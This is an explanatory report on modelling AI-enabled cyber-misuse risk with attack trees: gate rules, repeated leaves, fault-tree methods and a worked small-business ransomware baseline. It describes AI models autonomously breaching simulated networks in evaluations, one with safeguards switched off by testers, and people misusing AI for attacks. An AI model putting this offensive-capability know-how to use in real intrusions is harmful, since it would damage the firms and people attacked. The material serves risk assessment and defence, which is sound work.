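# Estimating AI-enabled cyber-misuse risk with attack trees when step probabilities are missing or contradictory

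## Attack trees, AI-assisted attacks and the missing numbers

An attack tree is a diagram in which an analyst breaks an attacker's goal down into the steps that would achieve it. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, introduced the method to readers of a programmers' magazine with the example of a safe. A shortened version of his tree looks like this:

- Open the safe (OR)
  - Pick the lock
  - Cut the safe open
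  - Learn the combination (OR)
    - Find it written down
    - Bribe the owner
    - Eavesdrop on the owner (AND)
      - Listen in on a conversation
      - Get the owner to say the combination

The goal at the top, opening the safe, is the root. Picking the lock is a leaf, a step that the analyst does not break down further. Learning the combination is an intermediate node, a sub-goal with steps of its own. Each word in brackets names a gate, the rule connecting a node to the nodes directly below it (its children). Under an AND gate every child must succeed, so listening in is useless if the owner never says the combination. An OR gate needs only one child to succeed, and the attacker may try them all.

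Schneier used only AND and OR gates. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, add a CHOICE gate for cases where any one child is enough but the attacker can try only one. A burglar with the time and tools to try several ways into a house faces an OR gate, which becomes a CHOICE gate if there is only time to try one. Many cyberattacks are attack chains, in which the attacker must complete a fixed sequence of steps, and each chain is a tree with a single AND gate.

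An attack tree without values only lists possible attacks. To learn how secure the safe is, the analyst gives each leaf a value, such as a cost or a probability of success, and then does a bottom-up calculation, working out each parent's value from its children's until reaching the root. In Schneier's example, which uses invented figures, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe. If the defender pays the person who knows the combination enough to raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, the cheapest attack still costs only $60,000, presumably because the thief would hire thugs instead. In real use, Schneier wrote, the leaf values would come from "painstaking research" on the safe itself. For AI misuse, most of the difficulty is in that research.

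Reliability engineers were drawing similar diagrams, called fault trees, well before 1999. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, cite a 1981 text on them. An engineer starts from an unwanted outcome, such as a system failure, and works backward to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Buldas, Gadyatskaya and colleagues (2018), in *Attribute Evaluation on Attack Trees with Incomplete Information*, call fault trees close relatives of attack trees. But they doubt that methods from reliability engineering fully meet the needs of security analysts, who calculate many things besides the probability of failure. A manufacturer can also count how often its pumps fail, whereas attackers look for the weakest route and change their tools, so a success rate from three years ago may describe attacks that nobody runs any more.

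### From one attempt to a year of harm

When the leaf values are probabilities, the root gives the chance that one attempt succeeds. A government or an AI developer usually wants to know how much harm to expect in a year, and for that the analyst needs three more quantities:

yearly risk = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success per attempt × harm per success

A ransomware scenario from the cyber report by Murray and colleagues illustrates the formula. Criminal groups of about ten people lock and steal the data of small and medium-sized firms and demand payment. The most likely values are 10 groups and 200 attempts per group per year, or 2,000 attempts a year. At one point in their reasoning, the researchers use round figures of 10% for the chance that an attempt succeeds technically and 30% for the chance that the victim then pays. Together these give a 3%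 chance of payment per attempt, or 60 payments a year. At $100,000 each, roughly the ransom these attackers hope for, the payments total $6 million a year, not including the victims' recovery costs.

The researchers' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile are 1 to 40 for the number of groups and 75 to 500 for yearly attempts per group. Multiplying the two low ends gives 75 attempts a year, and multiplying the two high ends gives 20,000. Neither extreme is likely, but the spread shows how much a yearly risk figure can depend on inputs that are not in the attack tree.

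A probability per attempt (3% here) is easy to confuse with a yearly frequency (60 payments a year). The frequency is a count of events, so unlike the probability it isn't capped at 100%, and it can rise while the probability stays the same. Published statistics often give neither quantity. One survey in the data collected by Murray and colleagues found that about 57% of small and medium-sized firms experienced a ransomware attack in the previous year. This is a share of firms, which can't be converted into a probability per attempt without knowing how many attempts those firms faced.

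The definition of an attempt matters just as much. One published count put ransomware attempts in 2022 at 493 million. Murray and colleagues calculated that if some 3,000 people carry out such attacks, each would be making about 500 attempts a day. They suspect that the count includes every phishing email or perhaps every automated scan. In their own model, an attempt begins only when the group tries to break into a vulnerable system it has already chosen. Estimates are distorted when an analyst takes the number of attempts from a source with one definition and the success rate from a source with another. A broader definition does no harm by itself, because the number of attempts rises and the success rate falls to match.

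### What AI adds

Analysts of AI misuse run the calculation at least twice. The baseline is the estimated risk when attackers get no significant help from AI. Uplift is the change from that baseline when attackers use an AI system of a stated capability. For their baseline, Murray and colleagues relied mostly on statistics from the two or three years before their report, reasoning that few attackers had yet adopted AI. Improving the baseline is now difficult because attackers have since adopted AI, so new incident data no longer show the risk without it.

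AI can change any of the four factors. Suppose it doubles the number of attempts in the ransomware scenario and raises the chance of success from 3% to 4.5%. Payments then rise from 60 to 180 a year. An analyst who looked only at the success rate would see a 50% increase in risk, when the risk had actually tripled. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects changes of roughly this kind. It judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

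To estimate an attack's probability of success, analysts need a common vocabulary for its steps. Most work on AI misuse takes this vocabulary from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour. In ATT&CK, a tactic is a category of attacker objective, such as initial access (getting into a network) or lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others). Murray and colleagues used a list of 14 tactics, each of which covers many techniques, the specific methods for reaching the objective. The value for a step is usually a conditional probability, the chance that the step succeeds given that specified earlier steps have succeeded. For example, the 60% that Murray and colleagues assign to initial access applies only to attackers who have already found a vulnerable system.

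AI systems now complete whole attacks in simulation. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that people or AI systems can attack safely. The two OpenAI models got through the institute's hardest range without human help in every completed run, although its designers had not deliberately included a way in. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never got through it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The conditions favoured the model, because the testers had switched off its cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start. In a separate set of tests, the security firm Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6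 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the firm's hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither model solved any challenge from the top level.

Evidence from real attacks is patchier. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, yet only 6.5% of the accounts had used AI for lateral movement. The ratings reflect how worrying a case is, not whether an attack would work. In early November, Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities. Three weeks later, Martin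 (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, all of them through familiar kinds of weakness. Both reports may be right, because criminals who switch to AI for attacks they would have made anyway increase the number of AI-assisted attacks but not the total.

An NCSC official wrote in December that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations", in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). None of the figures above would let an organisation calculate its risk. Most AI developers use capability thresholds, adding certain safeguards if a model passes a certain test. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues object that developers learn what a model can do this way, but not how much harm to expect or how much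 of it the safeguards prevent. They point to aviation, where the US regulator requires that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. With an estimate in dollars or incidents per year, an AI regulator could set a similar limit and check a model against it. In the cyber report, however, the same team advises against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now. They hope instead that published figures will let experts see exactly where they disagree.

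### Missing, misplaced and contradictory values

Nobody keeps a record of AI-assisted attacks comparable to airlines' logs of flight hours, and data on other kinds of attack are scarce too. Buldas and colleagues report that, in practice, smaller and more concrete steps are not easier to find values for, contrary to what users of attack trees have generally assumed. They describe three ways in which the data can be inadequate.

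Sometimes a leaf has no known probability. For example, police do not record how often safe owners write down the combination and leave it where a thief could find it, and few owners would admit to it in a survey. Without a probability for that leaf, the ordinary bottom-up calculation cannot give one for the root. In the ransomware scenario, the gap is in data on failed attempts, which an analyst needs to calculate a success rate. Gangs publicise their victims, and Murray and colleagues found plenty of counts of successful attacks but very little on failed ones.

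In other cases, a value exists only for an intermediate node or for the whole attack. A bank may know how many of its customers' cards criminals copied at cash machines last year. It is much less likely to know how many of those criminals used a device based on audio technology, to take an example from Buldas and colleagues. Results from cyber ranges can also cover only the whole attack. If GPT-6.2 Astra had got through the network in six of twelve runs, the score alone would not have shown which step stopped it in the other six. The ordinary calculation cannot use such figures, because it starts from the leaves and accepts values only there.

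Finally, an analyst can have several values that cannot all be true. Buldas and colleagues use a small tree in which a thief empties a bank account either at a cash machine, with a stolen card and PIN, or by hacking the online account. Suppose that, according to bank records, the shortest time the theft could take is five days, but a security expert says that hacking the account takes three. One of these values must be wrong, because hacking the account is one way to commit the theft. Murray and colleagues met a looser version of this problem when they estimated how many attacks a ransomware group attempts in a year. They got 150 from staff time, 350 from past successes, and 400 from the income a group needs to keep going.

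More data can create contradictions. Once every leaf has a value, the gates determine the value of every node above, so a separate figure for the whole attack will either match the calculated one or contradict it. A cyber-range result that would fill a gap in an incomplete tree can therefore conflict with a complete one.

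## Calculating the root when every leaf has a value

The bottom-up calculation is simple when every leaf has a value, yet the same leaf values can lead to several different answers. A small tree for stealing a company's data shows why. All of its values are invented:

- Steal the data (AND)
  - Get into the network (OR)
    - Route A: 30% chance of success, costs $10,000
    - Route B: 20% chance of success, costs $4,000
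  - Remove the data: 50% chance of success, costs $6,000

The 50% applies only to attackers who are already inside the network, and it is the same for both routes. Routes A and B are independent here, so failure on one does not make failure on the other more likely, though in real attacks it often does.

### One rule for AND, one for OR

For each quantity, or attribute, the analyst needs one rule for AND gates and another for OR gates. To find the cheapest attack, Schneier added the costs of an AND gate's children and took the cost of an OR gate's cheapest child. Under these rules, the cheapest way into the network is route B, at $4,000, and the whole theft costs $10,000.

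For an AND gate, the analyst multiplies the children's probabilities. For an OR gate, the analyst works out the chance that every child fails and subtracts it from 1. Route A fails 70% of the time and route B 80%, so both fail in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of attempts, and the attacker gets in on the other 44%. The attacker then removes the data in half of those cases, so the root probability is 0.44 × 0.5 = 22%.

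Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, discuss the rules for many attributes, including these:

| Attribute | AND gate | OR gate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the cheapest attack | sum | minimum |
| Shortest time, steps one after another | sum | minimum |
| Shortest time, steps in parallel | maximum | minimum |
| Lowest skill that is enough | maximum | minimum |
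| Greatest damage | sum | maximum |
| Probability of the likeliest attack | product | maximum |
| Probability of success if the attacker tries everything | product | 1 minus the product of the failure probabilities |

Time needs two rows because some steps can overlap and others can't. If getting into a network takes five days and removing the data takes three, the theft takes eight, because the attacker has to get in first. But a gang that needs five days to study its target and three to prepare its tools can do both at once and be ready in five. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues use a separate gate, the sequential AND, for steps that must happen in order, so that one tree can contain both kinds. If an attacker who would otherwise do several preparatory tasks in turn gives them to AI agents at the same time, the preparation takes as long as the longest task instead of the sum of them all,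 so the attack gets faster even if no single task does.

The calculation visits each node only once, so the tree's size is rarely a problem. *ADTool* (Kordy, Kordy and colleagues, 2013) describes a free program that evaluates trees of several thousand nodes instantly.

### Which questions the calculation can answer

Mauw and Oostdijk (2005), in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, treat a tree as a list of complete attacks. The example tree contains two, route A followed by removal and route B followed by removal. An analyst could value each attack separately and then combine the results, but calculating from the leaves up is quicker. The two methods are sure to give the same answer if the order and grouping of a node's children don't matter and the AND rule distributes over the OR rule, as multiplication distributes over addition in x(y + z) = xy + xz. Cost meets these conditions. For example,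 with costs in thousands of dollars, 6 + min(10, 4) and min(6 + 10, 6 + 4) both equal 10. Greatest damage and lowest skill also meet them, as do yes-or-no questions such as whether any attack is possible.

Mauw and Oostdijk's example of an attribute that fails the test is the cost of defending against every attack. A defender can stop an attack by blocking any one of its steps, so the rules for cost are reversed, with the minimum taken at AND nodes and the sum at OR nodes. Suppose that blocking route A costs 5, blocking route B costs 4 and blocking removal costs 7. Working up from the leaves gives min(5 + 4, 7) = 7. Working from the list of attacks gives 5 to stop the attack by route A plus 4 to stop the attack by route B, or 9. The bottom-up figure is right, because blocking removal stops both attacks for a single cost of 7. When an attribute fails the test, then, the two methods can give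 different answers, and the analyst still has to find out which is wrong.

Many questions are too vague to calculate. Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer (2012), in *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees*, give the example "What are the costs of the considered scenario?" The analyst has to know whether this means the attacker's or the defender's costs, and whether to calculate the minimum, maximum or average. It also matters whether the attacker can reuse tools. If route B and removal each include $3,000 for the same software, an attacker who buys it once pays $7,000 for the theft, but the sum rule gives $10,000.

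The trees that Kordy and colleagues study also include defences. In one of their examples, an outsider's attack on a server has a 40% chance of working and a firewall has a 40% chance of stopping it, so the attacker's overall chance of success is 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%. They warn that the probability rules work only if no action in the tree depends on another.

### Three readings of an OR gate

The 22% figure applies to attackers who try both routes. A CHOICE gate represents attackers who have time for only one. If they know that route A is more likely to succeed and pick it, the probability at the root is 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%. If they toss a coin, it is 12.5%, and if they take the cheaper route, it is 10%.

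A third reading is to add the branches, which gives (0.3 + 0.2) × 0.5 = 25%. Buldas and colleagues describe addition as the usual rule for the probability of an OR gate, but it is correct only if the two routes can never both succeed in the same attempt. Incident records that list a single entry route for each break-in meet this condition. If attackers got in by route A in 30% of all attempts and by route B in another 20%, they got in half the time. But if the 30% and 20% come from separate tests of each route, some attackers would have succeeded by both, and addition counts them twice. The analyst has to know how the source got its numbers before choosing a rule.

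At 2,000 attempts a year, the readings give 300 successes if attackers pick the likelier route, 440 if they try both, and 500 with simple addition. These differences don't cancel out when the analyst compares the baseline with the AI-assisted case. Suppose an AI system raises the success rate of route B from 20% to 30% and changes nothing else. If attackers try both routes, the root rises from 22% to 25.5%. If they pick the likelier route, the root stays at 15%, because the change only makes route B as likely to succeed as route A.

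AI can also change which reading applies. An attacker who had time for only one route may have time for both if an AI agent does much of the work. The probability at the root then rises from 15% to 22%, even though the leaf values stay the same. An analyst who measures uplift only step by step would miss the entire increase.

### Cost and probability together

By the rules above, the cheapest attack costs $10,000 and the probability of success is 22%. It would be natural to report these figures side by side, but no attack has both. The $10,000 attack goes by route B and succeeds 10% of the time. For a 22% chance, the attacker has to pay for both routes:

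| Attack | Cost | Probability | Expected profit if the data are worth $95,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route B and removal | $10,000 | 10% | –$500 |
| Route A and removal | $16,000 | 15% | –$1,750 |
| Both routes and removal | $20,000 | 22% | $900 |

One solution is to keep every attack that no other attack beats on both cost and probability. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues show how to calculate this list, called a Pareto front. All three attacks in the example stay on it because each costs more than the one before but is more likely to succeed.

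To predict which of them an attacker will choose, the analyst needs to know what success is worth. Jürgenson and Willemson (2008), in *Computing Exact Outcomes of Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, give each leaf a cost, a probability and two expected penalties, one if the step succeeds and one if it fails. The whole tree has a single gain, which the attacker receives on reaching the root. For each set of steps that could reach the root, they calculate

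expected profit = probability of success × gain – costs – expected penalties

and assume that the attacker chooses the most profitable set, or stays at home if every set makes a loss. The last column of the table applies this formula with no penalties. Neither route is worth trying alone, but the two together are.

Jürgenson and Willemson's example has the same structure as the data theft. Each of its three steps has an 80% chance of success and costs 1,100 including penalties, and the gain is 10,000. An attacker who tries one route expects a profit of 4,200. Trying both routes raises the expected profit to 4,380, because the better chance of getting in is worth slightly more than the 1,100 cost of the extra step.

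They wrote the paper to replace a quicker rule that Willemson and others had published in 2006. Under that rule, the analyst works from the leaves up and keeps only the more profitable child of each OR gate. To compare the children, the analyst must credit each with the full gain, as if getting into the network already meant having the data. In the data theft example, route A then seems to earn 0.3 × $95,000 – $10,000 = $18,500 and route B only $15,000. The analyst keeps route A, adds removal, and ends with a loss of $1,750, the worst result in the table. In tests on 500 random trees, the quick rule found the attacker's best set of steps only 17.4% of the time. It can underestimate the attacker's profit but never overestimate it, so a defender who relies on it may wrongly conclude that an attack is unprofitable.

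The exact calculation is slow because the number of possible sets of leaves doubles with each leaf added. Jürgenson and Willemson considered it impractical for trees with many more than 20 leaves. An attack chain through the 14 ATT&CK tactics with two alternatives at each step would have 28 leaves.

The profit formula also shows how AI could increase risk without making any attack more likely to succeed. In the example, the data must be worth about $91,000 before an attack pays. If AI halves the cost of every step, the threshold falls to about $45,000. The probability at the root is still 22%, but attacking smaller companies can now be profitable. This increases the number of attempts in the formula for yearly risk, and may lower the average harm per success.

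The model assumes that attackers can't give up halfway, a weakness Jürgenson and Willemson acknowledge. Attackers pay for every step in the set, even removing data from a network they never entered, whereas real attackers would stop. Someone who tries route B and pays for removal only after getting in spends $4,000 + 0.2 × $6,000 = $5,200 on average for a 10% chance of success, and breaks even if the data is worth $52,000. The model's threshold of $91,000 is therefore far too high for an attacker who works step by step.

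Analysts can also rule out whole branches that would be unprofitable for the attacker. In *Processing Multi-Parameter Attacktrees with Estimated Parameter Values* (2007), Jürgenson and Willemson worked through an example about leaking a company's secrets, using ranges instead of exact values. Ordinary espionage would earn the attacker between 25 and 54 million. Recruiting an insider would lose the attacker between 7 and 21 million, mostly because of the cost of recruitment and the penalties. Under the usual OR rule, the insider route would still add to the probability at the root because it has a chance of success, even though an attacker who cares about money would never use it.

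### When a leaf appears in two branches

So far, every leaf has appeared in the tree once. An analyst could also draw the data theft as an OR gate with two complete attacks below it, route A with removal and route B with removal, so that removal appears twice. The possible attacks are the same, and the cheapest still costs $10,000. But the two attacks have chances of 15% and 10%, so the bottom-up calculation now gives 1 – 0.85 × 0.90 = 23.5% instead of 22%. The result is higher because the calculation treats removal as two separate steps, which gives an attacker who got in by both routes two chances to take the data.

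The error can be larger and go the other way. Suppose that route B uses a stolen administrator's login, which lets the attacker take the data as well as get in:

- Steal the data (AND)
  - Get into the network (OR)
    - Route A
    - Stolen login
  - Take the data (OR)
    - Remove the data as before
    - Stolen login

The cheapest attack costs $4,000, since the attacker needs to steal the login only once. The bottom-up calculation counts the theft twice and gives $4,000 + $4,000 = $8,000. The probability of a successful attack is 32%. In 20% of attempts, the stolen login works and the attacker needs nothing else. In the other 80%, route A and ordinary removal must both work, which happens 15% of the time and adds 12 percentage points. The bottom-up calculation instead multiplies a 44% chance of getting in by a 60% chance of taking the data, which gives 26.4%.

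Repeating a leaf in different branches makes the calculated probability too high under an OR gate and too low under an AND gate. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that parallel time and lowest skill are still correct, because counting the same number twice doesn't change a maximum or a minimum.

Software can hide double counting. ADTool automatically gives leaves with the same name the same value, which prevents typing mistakes but doesn't stop a step from being counted twice. A repeated leaf may, however, represent two separate steps. An attacker who has to bribe two guards pays twice, and Mauw and Oostdijk allow for this by letting the same step occur more than once in an attack. The analyst has to decide for each repeated leaf whether doing the step once is enough.

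### How engineers calculate fault trees

Fault trees often have repeated leaves too, for instance when one power supply feeds several pumps. Buldas and colleagues note that engineers don't usually calculate fault trees from the leaves up. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the nuclear industry took up probabilistic risk assessment after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and the *Fault Tree Handbook* by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) became the leading technical reference on fault trees.

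Engineers first look for the minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that causes the top event, their name for the root, but would not if any one of the failures were missing. In an attack tree, the equivalent is an attack with no unnecessary steps. The original data theft has two such attacks, {route A, removal} and {route B, removal}. The version with the stolen login has {stolen login} and {route A, removal}.

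These sets are useful even without numbers. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* explains that a set with only one member, like the stolen login, is a single point of failure. Preventing a step that appears in every set, like removal in the original tree, would stop every attack in the tree.

To get a probability, engineers often use the rare-event approximation, which multiplies the values within each set and adds the results. For the original data theft, it gives 15% + 10% = 25%, the same as adding the branches of the OR gate. Both calculations are too high because they count twice the 3% of attempts in which both routes and removal would succeed.

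The error hardly matters for reliable machinery. If the three probabilities were 0.3%, 0.2% and 0.5%, the approximation would give 25 failures per million, which is too high by 0.03 failures per million. The software company PTC advises in *Cut Set Summation* that the method is acceptable for small probabilities, but that with larger ones the total can exceed 100%. Attack steps often have large probabilities, and AI may make them larger. If AI raised route A to 60%, route B to 50% and removal to 95%, the approximation would put the chance of theft at 104.5%, while the correct figure is 76%. An analyst who used the approximation for both the baseline and the AI-assisted case would also exaggerate the uplift, because the error grows with the probabilities.

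An exact alternative is the binary decision diagram, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the leaves. For the original tree, the first question is whether route A works. If it does (30%), the next question is whether removal works, and this path contributes 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%. If route A fails (70%), the next questions are whether route B works and then whether removal works, and this path contributes 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 7%. No attempt can follow both paths, so their probabilities can be added, for a total of 22%. The method is also exact when a leaf appears more than once in the tree, because no path includes the same leaf twice. The 32% for the stolen login came from this kind of reasoning, starting with whether the login works.

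In the worst case, the diagram grows exponentially with the number of leaves. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that finding the smallest successful attack is NP-hard when leaves repeat, so a method that is fast on every tree is unlikely to exist. They add that the diagrams usually stay compact in practice. An analyst modeling an AI-misuse scenario with a few dozen leaves has little reason to use the approximation.

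### Random failures and deliberate attackers

A better algorithm doesn't help if the gates model the wrong behaviour. The OR rule with multiplied failure chances suits machinery. All the pumps in a plant run whether or not one has already failed, and which one fails doesn't depend on where the damage would be greatest. Attackers, by contrast, decide what to try, in what order, and when to stop.

The estimated value of a defence depends on how attackers choose between routes. Suppose the company makes route A harder, cutting its success rate from 30% to 10%. If attackers try both routes, the probability at the root drops from 22% to 14%. If they always pick the likelier route, they now switch to route B, and their chance of success falls from 15% to 10%. An analyst who forgot that they can switch would expect it to fall to 5%, and would overestimate the defence's effect by a factor of two.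 The defence has no effect on attackers who were already using route B because it is cheaper.

Attackers can also try again, and how much this helps them depends on whether the attempts are independent. If each attempt had an independent 22% chance, five attempts would succeed at least once 71% of the time. The 20% for route B could mean that the method works one time in five against any company, or that one company in five has the weakness and the method always works there. Three attempts against the same company would succeed at least once 49% of the time in the first case, but only 20% in the second. AI makes repeated attempts easier, so it would raise the risk considerably in the first case and do little in the second, at least for a single target. An analyst who includes retries in the probability of success must not count them again as separate attempts in the yearly total.

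The same tree can have different values for different attackers. Schneier wrote that analysts have to combine the tree with knowledge of the attacker, including their skill, access, money and attitude to risk. Organised criminals may accept expensive attacks and the risk of prison, whereas bored graduate students probably won't resort to bribery or blackmail. In the data theft example, an attacker with $15,000 can afford only route B and succeeds 10% of the time, while one with $20,000 can afford both routes and succeeds 22% of the time. If half of all attempts come from each group, the average success rate is 16%, which matches neither group's rate.

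## Choosing the steps of an AI-assisted attack

Since one tree can have different values for different attackers, an analyst has to decide whose attack to model before choosing its steps. In their cyber report, Murray and colleagues, a team led by the AI risk organisation SaferAI, define each scenario by an actor, a target and a method. They place actors on a five-level scale from the research institute RAND, which runs from amateurs (level 1) to the most capable state agencies on top-priority operations (level 5). They ended up with nine scenarios:

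| Actor level | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small and medium-sized firms, regional banks | Phishing and redirected invoices |
| 2 | Organisations with sensitive data, such as law firms | Bought login details, data theft and extortion |
| 2 | Small and medium-sized firms | Phishing for login details to sell |
| 3 | Banks, retailers, telecom and internet companies | Overloading a service with traffic |
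| 3 | Small and medium-sized firms | Ransomware |
| 3 | Large firms | Ransomware |
| 4 | Regional power company | Sabotage |
| 4 | Power company serving several states | Sabotage |
| 5 | Aerospace and weapons company | Espionage |

To narrow down the possible combinations, the team favoured attacks that had been common, dropped unrealistic ones and near-duplicates, and kept only those in which they expected AI to help noticeably. Because of that last condition, a finding that AI helps in most of the nine scenarios is weak evidence of how often it helps attackers in general. The method also works poorly for attacks that nobody attempts yet, because their baseline is zero and an increase from zero to ten attacks a year can't be expressed as a multiple.

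The analyst also has to decide where the attack ends. In the third scenario, the criminals finish once they put the stolen login details up for sale, but most of the harm comes later, when a buyer uses them. Murray and colleagues modelled the theft in detail and added a rough estimate for a later ransomware attack. They suggest future work could link models of the two attacks, so that the root of one tree becomes a leaf of the other.

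### Which tactics become steps

For each scenario, the team went through the 14 ATT&CK tactics and left out any whose failure would not clearly ruin the attack. In the small-business ransomware scenario, they left out persistence (keeping long-term access) because gangs increasingly finish before they need it. They also left out two tactics they had already counted elsewhere: stealing passwords, which overlaps with privilege escalation (gaining administrator rights), and hiding from security software, which is part of almost every step.

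Two tactics, reconnaissance (finding a target) and resource development (obtaining tools), stayed in the model with a probability of 100% because a gang never starts an attempt without them. Another reason, in the scenario about selling login details, is that one round of preparation serves thousands of phishing emails, so it isn't a step in the attack on any particular victim. AI can still improve the preparation, but the analyst has to record the improvement as more attempts or as better chances of success in later steps.

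A tactic counts as one step even if attackers use it several times. For instance, a gang may move from machine to machine many times, and the experts give a single probability that covers all the moves. This keeps the model small but makes the probability harder to estimate, because the experts have to judge how many moves the attack needs and whether later ones get easier once the gang has found a method that works.

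Murray and colleagues split a tactic into techniques only if the techniques are essential to the scenario and AI helps with some of them more than others. The analyst must also have a fair idea of how the attacker proceeds, which is rarely the case when the attacker is a state agency. They see no point in splitting a tactic that almost always succeeds. After splitting a tactic, they join its techniques with an AND, OR or CHOICE gate.

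The small-business ransomware scenario splits only one tactic, impact, into separate steps. The modelers doubted that AI would help much with locking files but thought it might help with negotiating the ransom, so they made the victim's payment its own step.

### Is a chain of tactics an attack tree?

The team also considered drawing a full attack tree of a typical company network, but decided against it for three reasons. A tree of one network would not capture how the effect of AI differs between networks. Data about particular network set-ups are scarce. And a full tree might need more expert estimates than anyone could collect, with so many dependencies between them that the model would overfit to quirks in the limited data.

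The first objection applies to relying on one network, but an analyst could draw trees for several networks, or one tree with leaves general enough to fit most of them. The second applies to tactics too, since Murray and colleagues found that public data rarely include success rates for attack steps. The third objection is the most convincing. In the small-business ransomware scenario, each expert had to give 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI capability. A tree with 40 leaves would need 200 estimates for the leaves, plus more for how the leaves depend on each other.

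The team's alternative, a chain of tactics, is a coarse attack tree with a small branch for each tactic they split, so the bottom-up calculation still applies.

The coarse tree mostly loses the attacker's alternatives. Some are hidden inside the leaf values. For example, the team's 50% for execution, which means running malicious code on the victim's machines, includes the chance that attackers try a second method if the first fails. Other alternatives are outside the tree. Criminals can get into a company through a software vulnerability, a stolen password or a phishing email, but the scenario covers only vulnerabilities. Murray and colleagues allow for this when they estimate the number of actors. They start from 32 suitable groups, assume that 29% get in through vulnerabilities, and arrive at roughly 10.

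A more detailed tree would model the way in as a CHOICE gate. Suppose AI made vulnerabilities so easy to exploit that all 32 groups switched to that way in. The scenario's risk would more than triple even if the success rate stayed the same, but much of the increase would have moved from other scenarios. An analyst who looked only at this scenario would overestimate the uplift.

### A baseline for small-business ransomware

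The targets in this scenario have 75 to 250 employees, yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million, and reasonable basic security. Murray and colleagues estimated the following baseline probabilities, each of which assumes that the attackers have completed the steps above it:

| Step | Most likely value | Range (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 100% | 100% |
| Resource development | 100% | 100% |
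| Initial access | 60% | 25–90% |
| Execution | 50% | 20–90% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 25–90% |
| Discovery (exploring the network) | 85% | 70–95% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collection (gathering data) | 90% | 75–95% |
| Command and control (directing the attack remotely) | 90% | 80–100% |
| Exfiltration (removing the data) | 85% | 70–90% |
| Impact (locking files) | 80% | 60–90% |
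| Financial theft (the victim pays) | 30% | 15–50% |

Multiplying the most likely values in all the rows gives a 1.9% chance that an attempt ends in payment. Leaving out the last row gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds technically.

The choice between 6.4% and 1.9% depends on how the analyst measures harm. Murray and colleagues assume that recovery costs every victim $650,000 and that the 30% who pay the ransom pay $550,000 on average. Averaged over all victims, the ransom is $165,000, which brings the total harm to $815,000 per successful attack. This total already includes the 30% chance of payment, so the matching probability is 6.4%. At 2,000 attempts a year, they estimate the yearly harm at about $102 million. An analyst who used 1.9% instead would count the chance of payment twice, leave out the recovery costs of victims who refuse to pay, and get about $31 million.

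The ranges are widest for initial access, execution and privilege escalation. Multiplying the probabilities of all the technical steps gives 0.1% with the low end of each range and 43% with the high end. Both extremes are implausible, but using only the most likely values makes the estimate look far more certain than it is.

The model also treats each step as a complete success or a complete failure. If a gang locks the files without stealing anything, it has failed at collection and exfiltration, so the model counts no harm, even though the victim still has to restore its systems. Without those two steps, the product of the step probabilities would be 8.4%. If the other values stayed the same, about 2% of attempts, or 40 a year, would cause serious damage that the model leaves out.

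### From benchmark scores to step values

To estimate uplift, the team needed risk indicators, which are measurable results that an analyst can use to infer the values in a risk model. They looked at two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and chose Cybench, which consists of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

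The team linked each uncertain value to one of two benchmarks, BountyBench or Cybench. BountyBench informs initial access, execution, privilege escalation, the number of groups and the number of attempts. Cybench informs lateral movement, impact, the chance of payment, the size of the ransom and the recovery cost. Some of these links are weak. For example, neither benchmark tests negotiation. The team used Cybench to infer the chance of payment partly because its cryptography tasks give some idea of how well a gang could encrypt files, but many of the experts who had to use this link found it hard to generalise from the benchmark to ransom payments.

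The experts estimated each value at five levels of AI capability. Each level is defined by the hardest benchmark task the AI can solve, and the experts were to assume that it could also solve every easier one. Real systems don't always fit this assumption. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running the model o3, had solved five BountyBench tasks, which were at positions 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in the team's ranking from easiest to hardest. These positions add up to 113. The positions from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the team treated Codex as able to solve the first 14 tasks and nothing harder. Codex had actually solved only two of those 14 tasks, along with three much harder ones.

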